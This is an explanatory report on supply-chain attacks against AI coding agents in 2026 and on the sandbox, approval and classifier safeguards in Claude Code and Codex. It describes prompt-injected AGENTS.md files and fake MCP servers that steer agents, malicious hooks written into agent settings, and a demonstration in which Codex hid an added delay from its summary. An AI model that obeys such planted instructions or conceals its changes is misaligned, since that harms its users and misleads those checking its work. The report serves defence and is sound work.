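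The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because ClawHavoc and the attack on Cline came earlier and also reached users through the channels that distribute agents and their add-ons. Plugin4Shell is more unusual in that it defeated a precaution that careful companies had been told to take.

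AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter for add-ons, and it says customers who used them were not affected. It therefore benefits if companies conclude that public marketplaces are unsafe. But the flaw is easy to test for by sending an agent the wrong commit and checking whether the agent installs it.

Marketplaces can fix only part of the problem. One form of the attack needs a repository host that allows a branch (a named line of development) to be given a name that looks like a commit identifier. GitHub rejects such names, so a marketplace could block this form by accepting only plugins hosted there. AIR points out that this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support and would not stop the form that works on Gemini CLI.

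A complete fix requires the agent to compare the two identifiers and refuse to install the plugin if they differ. AIR therefore tells users to update their agents. A company that kept its agents on an older version for safety would still have the flaw and would get little protection from its plugin pins.

Even a pin that works covers only the files in the pinned version. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes AIR's harmless test skill of June 2026, which showed that approval does not cover content fetched later.

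### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor can run extensions written for Microsoft's editor, VS Code. Its own marketplace gets them from Open VSX and serves them from a cache. On October 29, 2026, an attacker used a stolen credential to put tampered copies of the Claude Code extension in this cache.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, the marketplace served the malicious extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or roughly 11 hours. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected, based on the number who requested the relevant cached versions that day.

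#### Which marketplace it was

An early report, OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), said on October 30 that the official extension had been compromised and that the malicious version was on Open VSX. It named the Anthropic employee who owned the listing there, though OpenSourceMalware said it did not know whether the employee's account had been compromised. Further down, the report acknowledged that the origin of the files it analyzed was "not established" and that the files did not prove a breach at Anthropic.

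Cursor investigated for two weeks and reached a different conclusion. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* (November 13) states that Open VSX never had the malware, Anthropic did not publish the tampered copies, and the attacker had not used a flaw in Anthropic's product. An Anthropic staff member had already written on X that the versions on Anthropic's official channels were fine and that only Cursor users were affected. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that The Register quoted the post.

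Cursor's account is more credible. The company could examine its own cache, and it had little reason to accept blame if the fault lay elsewhere. The confusion may have arisen because Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, so a file downloaded through Cursor could look like an Open VSX release. The distinction matters because users of other editors that rely on Open VSX had no need to clean their computers.

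#### How the attacker got in

The attack began at Fireworks AI, a company that provides AI systems to other businesses. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a data store the two companies shared. The attacker obtained this key and copied records of users' sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025. Cursor had permission to train models on these records.

A few of the records still contained credentials. Cursor says this exposed the credentials of less than 0.01% of its customers, but they were enough to let the attacker into some of the online services Cursor used. There the attacker found more data, including old source code and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. The attacker then used a credential stolen from Cursor's internal data to access the extension cache.

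*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports Fireworks' account of two breaches. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6, and investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group motivated by money. In the second, on October 24, attackers reached development machines through a cloud provider and took datasets, among other things. Either breach could have exposed Cursor's key.

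Credentials left in saved conversations thus helped an attacker tamper with software for thousands of people who had no connection to those conversations.

#### What the tampered extension did

The extension still worked, so users had little reason to suspect it. OpenSourceMalware found that only one file differed from the normal release. The attacker had put 66 lines of code ahead of Anthropic's, and the added code ran when the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never started a conversation with Claude.

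The added code sent the attacker information about the computer and its user, including the names, but not the values, of settings that appeared to hold passwords or keys. It also tried to let the attacker log in remotely, even after a restart.

The remote login would have failed on most computers because turning on the login service requires administrator rights, which Cursor says the extension usually did not have. Stealing files would not have required those rights. The login may still have worked for developers who had already turned on the service, because the code tried to start it only if it was off.

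Even where the login failed, the extension added the attacker's login key and installed a program that kept trying to connect. Cursor worked with the cloud provider to take the attacker's server offline, which cut off these connections. Cursor also warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove everything, and advised affected users to replace their credentials from a computer they trusted.

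In its first notice, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 as malicious. It revised the notice the next day. The Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, adds version 2.1.312 and limits the problem to Windows and macOS. The revised notice also corrects the digital fingerprints of the tampered files. For example, the Windows fingerprint first listed for 2.1.313 belonged to 2.1.312. A company that searched its computers using only the first list could have missed some infected machines.

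The attacker only needed an extension that many developers would install, and Claude Code, a popular coding agent, served that purpose. The malware did not give Claude Code any instructions, but an attacker who managed to log in would have had access to the user's account and any agents running under it.

### What each safeguard guarantees

Review, pinning, signing and automatic updating are easy to confuse because a marketplace may use all of them at once, but each establishes something different about an add-on.

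A reviewer's judgment of code can become outdated, which is why ClawHub, for example, repeats its scans daily. Pinning keeps the user on the version that passed review, if the installer checks what it receives. It also keeps any flaws the reviewer missed, so the pinned version may still be unsafe.

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, so its value depends on who holds the key. Microsoft's marketplace signs extensions when developers publish them, and VS Code checks the signature during installation. This check can reveal tampering after publication, but a malicious developer's extension would pass it. Provenance attestations have a similar limit, and in 2026 worms spread through packages with valid attestations.

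Automatic updating delivers new versions quickly. It guarantees nothing about what they contain.

| Safeguard | postmark-mcp | Plugin4Shell | Cursor's marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before installation | Would have approved the first 15 versions | Could approve code that the agent did not install | Would have approved Anthropic's release, not the tampered copy |
| Pinning | Would have kept the honest version | Failed because the agents did not check the commit | A version number was not enough, but a file fingerprint would have exposed the change |
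| Publisher's signature | Would have been valid, since the author made the change | Could have exposed the replacement if the attacker lacked the signing key | Would have exposed the change if the editor checked it against Anthropic's key |
| Automatic updating | Delivered the malicious version | Could deliver a malicious plugin, but also the agent's fix | Could deliver the tampered copy |

The Cursor case shows that pinning a version number gives weak protection. The attacker's files were numbered 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, so a user who had pinned either version and downloaded it during those 11 hours could have received malware. A fingerprint computed from Anthropic's own file would not have matched the attacker's. The fingerprint would have had to come from outside Cursor's cache, since an attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace a fingerprint stored beside it.

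A publisher's signature is more convenient because the editor can keep the publisher's public key and use it to check each update, so the user does not need a new fingerprint for every release. A signature would not have helped with postmark-mcp, where the publisher was the attacker, or if an attacker stole the signing key or took over the process that signs releases.

### Updating quickly or waiting

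Setting a minimum age for new versions gives defenders time to find malware. A one-day wait would have protected users from the malicious Nx and Cline releases, but not from the copied Paperclip skills, which stayed up for weeks.

Waiting might also have failed in the Cursor case. The attacker put the tampered files under existing version numbers, so a rule based on the original publication date could have treated them as older than they were. The user would have had to go by the age of the file itself, but an ordinary version history does not record when a cached file changed.

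Automated monitoring caught the Cline release within minutes, so defenders do not always need a victim to install a bad version before they can discover it. But if everyone waited to install new versions, malware that can only be detected in use could go unnoticed for longer.

The stronger argument against delaying updates is that they also fix security flaws. In June 2025, Anthropic fixed a critical flaw in its Claude Code extensions for VS Code and other editors. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that when a user opened a malicious web page, the site could connect to the extension on their computer and might then be able to run commands there.

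Anthropic announced the flaw on June 23 and released fixed versions. A user who waited seven days to update would have kept the vulnerable extension for a week after attackers could read about the flaw. According to Datadog Security Labs, all the vulnerable versions were later removed from the extension stores, but removal does not update the copies that people already have.

One option is to delay ordinary updates but install security fixes immediately, which requires a trustworthy way to tell them apart. An attacker who can publish a malicious version can also label it an urgent fix, so the update's own description is not enough. A separate advisory is better evidence, particularly if it comes through a channel that the publishing account does not control.

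The right delay also depends on the add-on. An extension that websites can reach may need a fix within hours, so a long wait is dangerous. A small tool with one job, such as sending email, may go months without needing an update, so users lose little by pinning it and reading the changes before accepting a new version. Users of postmark-mcp who did this would have had to notice one added line.

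## Worms that write themselves into agents' settings, 2026

In the Nx and Cline cases, attackers stole a project's credential and used it to tamper with that project. A worm, or self-spreading malware, can move from one project to the next. In 2026, worms of the Shai-Hulud family stole publishing credentials from developers' computers and used them to infect other packages those developers maintained. Some of the worms also wrote commands into the settings of AI agents and code editors, so that the malware would run again after the developer removed the package.

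The Shai-Hulud family is named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) dates the first version to September 2025 and the Mini Shai-Hulud variant to April 2026. Security companies suspect that a group called TeamPCP runs Mini Shai-Hulud. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group released the worm publicly in mid-May, so similar code in a later attack does not show that TeamPCP was behind it.

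### Six minutes at TanStack

TanStack maintains open-source libraries for building web applications. One of them, react-router, had more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Kennedy (2026) of Endor Labs. The attack that later reached Nx began on May 11, when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes.

The attacker did this without stealing a maintainer's npm token, as Linsley (2026) explains in the project's own account, *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise*. The attacker proposed a change to the code, and an automated job built the proposed version before anyone approved it. During the job, the attacker's code put tampered files into a cache, a store of files that several jobs share to save time. The attacker emptied the proposal and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started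 the release job. This job loaded the tampered files, and the malware took a short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory.

Cline's build system had a similar weakness. Adnan Khan had described this kind of attack in 2024. TanStack's developers had tried to make the exposed job read-only, but the restriction did not apply to the cache.

The malware ran on any computer that installed one of the packages. It collected keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm, looked up the other packages its victim maintained, and republished them with the malware inside. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions across npm and PyPI by May 12, based on counts from the security companies Aikido and Snyk that were still changing. The affected publishers included the automation company UiPath and the AI company Mistral.

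An outside researcher posted a full analysis on GitHub at about 19:50 UTC, 24 to 29 minutes after the malicious versions appeared. TanStack had no alert of its own. Linsley thinks it was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, because that made the attack easier to notice.

The warning did not stop people from installing the packages. npm does not let publishers withdraw a version if other packages depend on it, so TanStack could only mark most of the versions as deprecated, starting at about 21:00, and ask npm to delete the files. npm did so later that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The Nx contributor whose token later gave an attacker access to Nx Console installed a TanStack package about 50 minutes after the public warning.

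Even an immediate warning would have come too late for Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on the company's build machines to 19:21, about a minute after the first malicious versions appeared. Waiting a day before installing new versions would have protected both Nx and Grafana Labs, provided their tools enforced the wait.

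TanStack emptied its caches and restructured the exposed job that evening. It later considered restricting code proposals from outsiders, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks* (2026). GitHub, which runs npm, has outlined a plan for "staged publishing", which would add a review period, devtake reports. The US government added the compromise to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) gives June 10 as the deadline for action.

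### What a valid attestation proves

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations, although no maintainer had approved them.

To create an attestation, a release job first gets a short-lived proof of its identity from GitHub. A signing service accepts this proof and issues a certificate, which the job uses to sign a record of the repository and job that produced the package. Malware running inside the job can obtain the same proof and certificate, so its signature is genuine.

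Tenable lists forging attestations among Mini Shai-Hulud's capabilities, but "forging" is misleading. Unit 42 (2026) found code for the same technique in ChainDrop, a later worm, and pointed out that the resulting attestation would be true, because the package would come from the release job it named. The attacker wrote the code only for OpenSearch's JavaScript client, and Unit 42 did not see it run.

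A valid attestation shows where a package was built and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the build job ran only the maintainers' code, that the source code was safe, or that anyone meant to publish a release. How much checking the attestation would have revealed depends on how the attacker got in.

| Case | Attestation | What a check would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025, and Cline, February 2026 | Missing | The package had not come through the project's usual release process |
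| TanStack, May 2026 | Valid | Nothing wrong, since the malware came from the cache and the project's source code was clean |
| keyv, the first project ChainDrop infected, August 2026 | Valid | The package came from the real repository, where a reviewer could have found the malicious change |

Dimitrov (2026) reports in *ChainDrop npm Supply Chain Attack Compromises Hundreds of Packages* that the attacker changed keyv's source code and then started the project's normal release job. Datadog Security Labs identified the malicious change in keyv's repository the same day in *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026).

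Attestations still help against an attacker who has stolen a token and uploads a package directly, but it is dangerous to treat them as a sign that a package is safe. In June, Miasma, another worm in the same family, spread through Red Hat packages with authentic signatures. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that these packages got past scanners that trusted signed packages.

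Linsley says the underlying problem is that individual releases get no review. Once a project sets up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the release job can publish. He suggests manual review, or a check that each release came from the expected step of the job. Nx's rule that a second person must approve each release serves the same purpose.

### Hooks that outlast the package

Uninstalling an npm package deletes the package's files, but it does not undo changes its code made elsewhere. A worm can copy itself into the developer's project and add to the project's agent settings a hook that makes Claude Code run the copy at the start of every session. The developer might replace the bad package with a clean version, open Claude Code to check the project, and infect the computer again.

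VS Code can similarly run a task when someone opens a project folder. Google Threat Intelligence Group has analyzed a malicious task file that used this feature to download and run an attacker's code. Teams also use such features legitimately, for example to set up a new colleague's computer. But if a worm saves its changes to the shared repository, a colleague who never installed the bad package can start the malware by downloading the project and opening its folder.

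SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) describes the usual request to trust a new project as a one-time prompt that developers accept without reading. The prompt gives even a careful developer little protection if the worm changes a project she already trusts.

Unlike the Nx malware's requests, a hook does not depend on the model following instructions. The Shai-Hulud worms use the agent mainly as a program that developers reliably open.

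Tenable lists hooks aimed at coding agents among Mini Shai-Hulud's features. TanStack's advisory, published as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) within hours of the attack, does not mention them. A developer who followed only the advisory would have replaced her credentials and reinstalled her packages but could have left a hook in place.

### Miasma: spreading through repositories

Miasma appeared on June 1 in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. Two days later it was also spreading through malicious files that the attackers put directly into GitHub repositories, where a security check limited to packages would not have found them.

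SafeDep examined one such change, which looked like a routine update from an automated account. It added one file containing the malware and five settings files that would start it. Across the campaign, SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories and seven kinds of settings file, covering Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. Some of these files started the malware when a developer opened the folder or began an agent session, and others when a developer installed the project's dependencies or ran its tests.

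The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a developer only had to download an affected repository and open it in a coding agent. It doesn't mention the trust prompt, but this omission makes little practical difference if developers accept the prompt as readily as SafeDep believes.

On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, including the entire Durable Task family of programming tools. The Next Web, citing OpenSourceMalware, reports that GitHub contained the attack within 105 seconds. HaystackID cautions that the public record does not establish whether the disabled repositories contained Miasma's agent hooks. The count of disabled repositories also does not measure how many people the attack harmed.

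Attackers had already compromised Durable Task in May. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports an allegation that they got back in with credentials stolen then. The allegation comes from OpenSourceMalware and the software company Cloudsmith, which suggested that Microsoft had never fully replaced the credentials. Microsoft said it had reviewed and restored the repositories, according to Expert Insights. A spokesperson quoted in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* said the company was still investigating and would contact customers if they needed to act.

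The attacks on npm continued. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) relays Microsoft's finding that on June 24, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish more than 20 malicious package versions in under three seconds. That was too fast for any maintainer to stop the release by hand.

### ChainDrop: more than 400 packages

ChainDrop began on August 4, when an attacker took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer. Keyv, a library for storing data, had more than 600 million downloads in the previous month, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). Elastic's automated monitoring of npm alerted its researchers that morning.

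Elastic Security Labs and Unit 42 both counted more than 400 infected packages. SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* gives 440 packages and more than 2,200 malicious versions. Aikido counted at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026). Aikido's figures cannot simply be a later total from the same list, because its version count is lower.

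Neither these counts nor the packages' large download totals show how many computers ChainDrop infected. Unit 42 detected the worm running in 10 environments. Unit 42 also found 453 public GitHub repositories that matched the ones ChainDrop creates for stolen data, but they belonged to only five accounts. The oldest dated from May 11, so earlier worms may have created some of them.

To spread through npm, the worm usually needed a token that could publish without a second login factor. With a suitable credential, it could also spread through GitHub by adding its hooks to as many as 50 branches of every repository it could reach, so a developer who cleaned only the main branch could leave many copies behind. The changes had the author name "claude", as did a malicious change in the TanStack attack. Linsley notes that the attacker made up this identity. In a project where Claude Code often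 contributes, a reviewer could easily mistake such a change for routine work.

At least one version of the Claude Code hook did not work. Unit 42 found that the hook's launcher looked for the malware in the wrong folder, so starting Claude Code did not run the worm, although opening the project in VS Code did. Elastic Security Labs warns about both routes and describes a different arrangement of the files. Unit 42 traced the files in more detail, so it is probably right about the sample it studied, but the attacker released several versions, and another may have had a working hook.

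npm 12 and later versions block the kind of installation script that ChainDrop used, according to Elastic Security Labs. The change protects developers who have updated npm from the worm's main route onto their computers. It does nothing about hooks that are already in a repository, because agents and editors run those without npm.

### False tools and instruction files

Malware can also change files that affect what the model does. SANDWORM_MODE, which Tenable counts as part of the Shai-Hulud family, added a fake MCP server to agents' settings. It spread through packages whose names resembled those of popular tools. Three imitated Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw, according to a Socket report reposted by k-reel (2026).

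An agent can start a fake MCP server automatically, much as it runs a hook, and the server's tool descriptions can contain prompt injections. Uninstalling the original package does not remove the server's entry in the agent's settings or any copy of the server stored elsewhere.

In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for agents, reported an attack that used an AGENTS.md file, a text file of project instructions that Codex reads before it starts work. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes finding the file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, but one section contained instructions to install a malicious npm package. Forever Security blocked the installation but could not determine how the file had arrived.

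Forever Security then tested the attacker's file on an isolated virtual machine. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the attack worked on Codex more than 90% of the time. Most of the tests used a harmless program in place of the malicious package. The file also made Codex add a false tool server to its own settings. These settings apply to the whole computer, so the server would start in later sessions in any folder, even if the user had deleted the file.

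A file the researchers wrote themselves made Claude Code leak a login token in about half of their tests. They found Claude harder to fool than Codex, but the file used on Codex had a different aim, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

It is unclear how much harm the original attack would have done. The malicious package came from a campaign against Windows computers, according to David, but the file's instructions relied on a macOS feature.

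A website could have put the file in the Downloads folder. David describes tests by BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Someone still has to start an agent in that folder, although Forever Security claims that "nobody has to click anything or make a mistake". The company says about half of its customers do start agents there, but those customers appear to be companies, so the figure does not mean that half of all users are exposed. David advises never starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user does not control.

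Forever Security believes OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files. OpenAI took a similar view of an earlier demonstration by NVIDIA's security researchers, in which a malicious package rewrote a project's AGENTS.md file. The new instructions made Codex add a delay to the user's program and leave the delay out of its summary. According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the attack was not much riskier than an ordinary compromised package.

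OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a malicious package, since the package's code is already running and could change the user's program without the agent's help. The argument is weaker for a file that a website saves to Downloads, because the attacker has no code running until the agent follows the file's instructions. An agent could reduce this risk by asking the user before following an instruction file in an unfamiliar folder.

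### Cleaning up after an infection

TanStack told everyone who had installed a malicious version to replace their exposed credentials immediately. But NewMaxx reports that the May malware could leave behind a program that monitors a stolen token and deletes the user's home folder if someone revokes it. NewMaxx therefore advises removing that program before revoking the token.

The evidence for this danger is limited. NewMaxx's report is a secondary account that draws on several security companies, and TanStack's advisory and postmortem do not mention deletion. Unit 42 found an installer for a token monitor in ChainDrop, but nothing in the sample started it. Still, checking for a monitor takes much less time than recovering lost files.

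ChainDrop also included a message claiming that revoking tokens would crash other companies' servers. Elastic Security Labs calls the message an attempt at intimidation, so victims should not delay revoking tokens because of it.

Taken together, the responders' advice suggests this order:

1. Find and remove any token monitor on the infected computer.
2. Replace the credentials from a different computer, as OSV's *MAL-2026-3495* (2026) recommends. Socket's order, reported in heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), starts with npm and GitHub, which the worm uses to spread, and then moves on to cloud services.
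3. Remove the malicious package and all the files it added to agent and editor settings, including those on other branches.
4. Clear the bad version from caches, saved build images and lockfiles, which record the exact versions a project installs.
5. Check every package and repository that the stolen credentials could have changed.

The first step matters most on a personal computer. A temporary build machine usually has no personal files to lose, so its owner can revoke the credentials at once.

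Lockfiles are easy to overlook. Unit 42 found a system whose owners had switched back to a clean release but still had the infected version in their lockfiles and caches, so version pinning kept the infected version in use.

Even after all five steps, some malware may remain. The OSV notice treats any computer that had the package installed as fully compromised and warns that removing the package may not remove everything else the attacker installed.

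Attackers can use a stolen token within seconds, but they may also return days later, so replacing every credential matters more than finishing a few minutes sooner. Grafana Labs replaced its credentials after the TanStack attack but missed one. On May 14, an attacker used it to start copying the company's repositories, then published a ransom demand the next day. Grafana Labs learned of the demand on May 16 and refused to pay.

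Grafana Labs engineers then checked 1,200 repositories for tampering and audited 280 applications connected to the company's GitHub account. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users. Grafana Labs has since introduced short-lived credentials with narrow permissions for its automated jobs, so any credential it misses in a future cleanup should expire before an attacker can return to use it.

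## Sandboxes and approval prompts in Claude Code and Codex

In most of these cases, the malware could do so much because it had all the access of the developer's account. Anthropic and OpenAI limit their agents mainly with sandboxes and approval prompts. A sandbox uses the operating system to keep commands from reaching files and websites outside set limits. Those limits apply however persuasive the attacker's text is. An approval prompt makes the agent ask before it takes an action, which helps only if whoever answers it notices the danger.

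### What each product does by default

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can normally edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. If the folder has no version control, which would let the user undo changes, Codex recommends a read-only mode.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Anthropic now starts most sessions in auto mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Users can switch to Manual mode and answer the approval prompts themselves.

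Both sandboxes apply to the shell commands an agent runs and to every program those commands start. On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing system. On Linux, they use a tool called bubblewrap.

Sandboxing Codex was harder on Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the system had nothing ready-made that suited a coding agent, so OpenAI built its own sandbox. The first version tried to block network access by changing settings that most programs respect, but a program could ignore them. The current version runs the agent's commands under one of two extra user accounts that it creates. A firewall rule blocks one account from the network and leaves the other connected.

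OpenClaw's maintainers also recommend a separate account, but Codex gives its new accounts permission to read many of the owner's files so that the agent stays useful. Setup requires an administrator's approval. OpenAI still offers a fallback that runs commands under a restricted form of the user's own account. This appears to be the first version, with its weaker network protection.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
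|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at the start | Off | On |
| Windows | Only inside WSL2, which runs Linux within Windows | OpenAI's own sandbox, or the Linux one inside WSL2 |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The same |
| What they can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
| Network, once the sandbox is on | No sites allowed at first | Off |
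| Who reviews requests at the start | A second model | The user |

By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a Linux computer lacks bubblewrap. A user who relies on the sandbox should therefore check that it is working.

### File limits and protected settings

The default limits protect most files from changes but leave them readable. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read files containing passwords and keys, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of such files to block. The user has to list them or block all reading outside the project.

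Claude Code can also hide a key from a command that needs to use it. The command receives a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real key in requests to sites the user has chosen. Malware that copied the placeholder would not have the real key. This feature requires an experimental setting that decrypts network traffic. On macOS, it works for keys in environment variables but not for keys in files, so Claude Code blocks access to those instead.

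OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer beta system for Codex that lets users mark each folder or file type as readable, writable or forbidden. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reported that in April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of the user's configuration. The beta system may have fixed this, but Duke's finding shows that documented rules do not always work in practice, so they are worth testing with a harmless file.

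Both products also protect some files inside the folders where commands can write. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks, to the VS Code settings folder, and to commands that Git runs automatically. A rule that allows writing to the rest of the folder does not lift this protection. A Shai-Hulud worm in a package that Claude Code installed inside its sandbox could not have added hooks to that project's Claude Code or VS Code settings.

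Codex makes three folders read-only, one with Git's records and two with settings and skills for agents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the other's settings folder as protected. If a developer uses both agents on one project, a malicious package installed through Codex could therefore write a hook for Claude Code that starts the malware the next time she opens Claude Code. She could prevent this by adding Claude Code's folder to the ones Codex may not change. OpenAI's list also omits the AGENTS.md file, which Forever Security saw an attacker use in October.

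### Network limits

Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct connection to the internet. Their requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each site against a list of allowed sites, which is empty at first. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new site. In auto mode, the agent names the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval covers only that command. A stricter setting refuses every site not on the list, without asking for approval.

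Users who turn off all approval prompts also lose most of this protection. In that mode, called bypassPermissions, the proxy lets commands reach unlisted sites unless the stricter setting is on.

A similar mistake is easy to make in Codex. Its network access is off by default, but a user who turns it on gives commands access to every site unless she also turns on a separate feature that restricts them to a list. Codex's web search is less exposed, because by default it reads OpenAI's stored copies of pages. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted, since a stored page can also contain a prompt injection.

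### When the agent has to ask

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. A user who turns on the sandbox can let commands inside it run without prompts, because it limits the damage they can do.

When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt marking the command as unsandboxed, and in auto mode, the classifier decides whether to allow the retry. If the user has already written a rule approving that command, the rule also covers the retry, so the command can run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users can turn off these retries.

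The classifier blocks actions such as running downloaded code, sending sensitive data to outsiders, deleting large amounts of data and weakening security settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. A hostile page or a hijacked agent's explanations therefore cannot directly influence its decisions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

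OpenAI has a similar option called Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. It reviews only requests that would otherwise go to the user, mostly requests to leave the sandbox. If users get too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises adjusting the sandbox first, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

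Codex can also ask before it uses a tool from an MCP server, and it always asks if the server describes the tool as destructive. This helps with servers that describe their risky tools accurately, but it would not have helped with postmark-mcp, whose tool had an ordinary description.

### What an administrator can enforce

Anthropic lets a company's administrators control these settings instead of leaving them to each developer. Administrators can turn on the sandbox for everyone, stop Claude Code from starting without it, forbid retries outside it and allow commands to connect only to sites on the company's list. They can also disable auto mode and bypassPermissions.

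If an administrator has forbidden retries, the settings in a project folder, which an attacker may have written, cannot loosen the sandbox. The developer can still loosen it in some ways through her personal settings, such as by exempting a command or making another folder writable. She can also type a command into an ordinary terminal, where Claude Code's limits do not apply.

Codex administrators can set requirements that users cannot override, including which sandbox modes users may choose. OpenAI (2026) describes its own setup, which rules out running Codex with full access. The company lets Codex reach a few known sites, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. It also keeps the logins for Codex and its MCP servers in the operating system's protected store. Codex records what the user asked, what the agent did and who approved it. When security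 software reports odd activity, OpenAI's staff can use these records to check whether the user wanted it.

### One malicious package, with and without limits

File limits and network limits each cover a gap that the other leaves. Suppose a developer asks her agent to install her project's packages, and an attacker has taken over one of them. Her version of npm runs that package's install script automatically. The script looks for keys and tries to send them to the attacker's server. It also tries to add a hook to the agent's settings.

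An approval prompt would probably not stop the installation. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert notes that a person asked to approve an install command judges only that command, not everything it will start. Claude Code's classifier would probably allow the installation too, because by default it lets the agent install packages that a project already lists.

Without a sandbox, the script can access everything the developer can. It finds cloud keys in her home folder and an npm publishing token, sends both to the attacker and adds the hook. The installation finishes normally, and she sees no further prompts because approval prompts cover the agent's actions, not what an approved program does afterward.

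With file limits only, the script cannot change the agent's protected settings, so the hook fails. It also cannot write to her terminal's startup files in her home folder. But under the default limits, it can still read the keys and send them out. A Codex user would be in this position if she had turned on network access without restricting it to listed sites. Blocking the script from reading her home folder would protect the keys there, but the script could still send out any keys it found in the project.

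With both limits, she allows connections only to the package registry, which the installation needs. The script may find the keys, but when it tries to connect to the attacker's server, the proxy blocks the connection or prompts her to approve the unfamiliar site. If she says no, the keys stay on her computer.

Network limits alone would leave a different gap. The script could not contact the attacker from inside the sandbox, but it could add a command to her terminal's startup files. The next time she opened a terminal, the command would run outside the sandbox and could send the keys. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for using both limits because a hijacked agent without file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

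Some risk remains even with both limits. The script can change the project's code, and that code will run without a sandbox if the developer later starts the program herself. If the script can read her npm publishing token, it may also be able to publish infected packages to the same registry it is allowed to download from, as the Shai-Hulud worms did, without connecting to any other site. She can prevent this by keeping the token where sandboxed commands cannot read it.

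### Approval fatigue

Asking the user more often does not necessarily make an agent safer, because people who see many similar prompts start to approve them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. This comparison is also inconclusive, because people may reject a plan when they just want the work done differently.

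A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 143 commands that testers refused, the classifier would have allowed only six.

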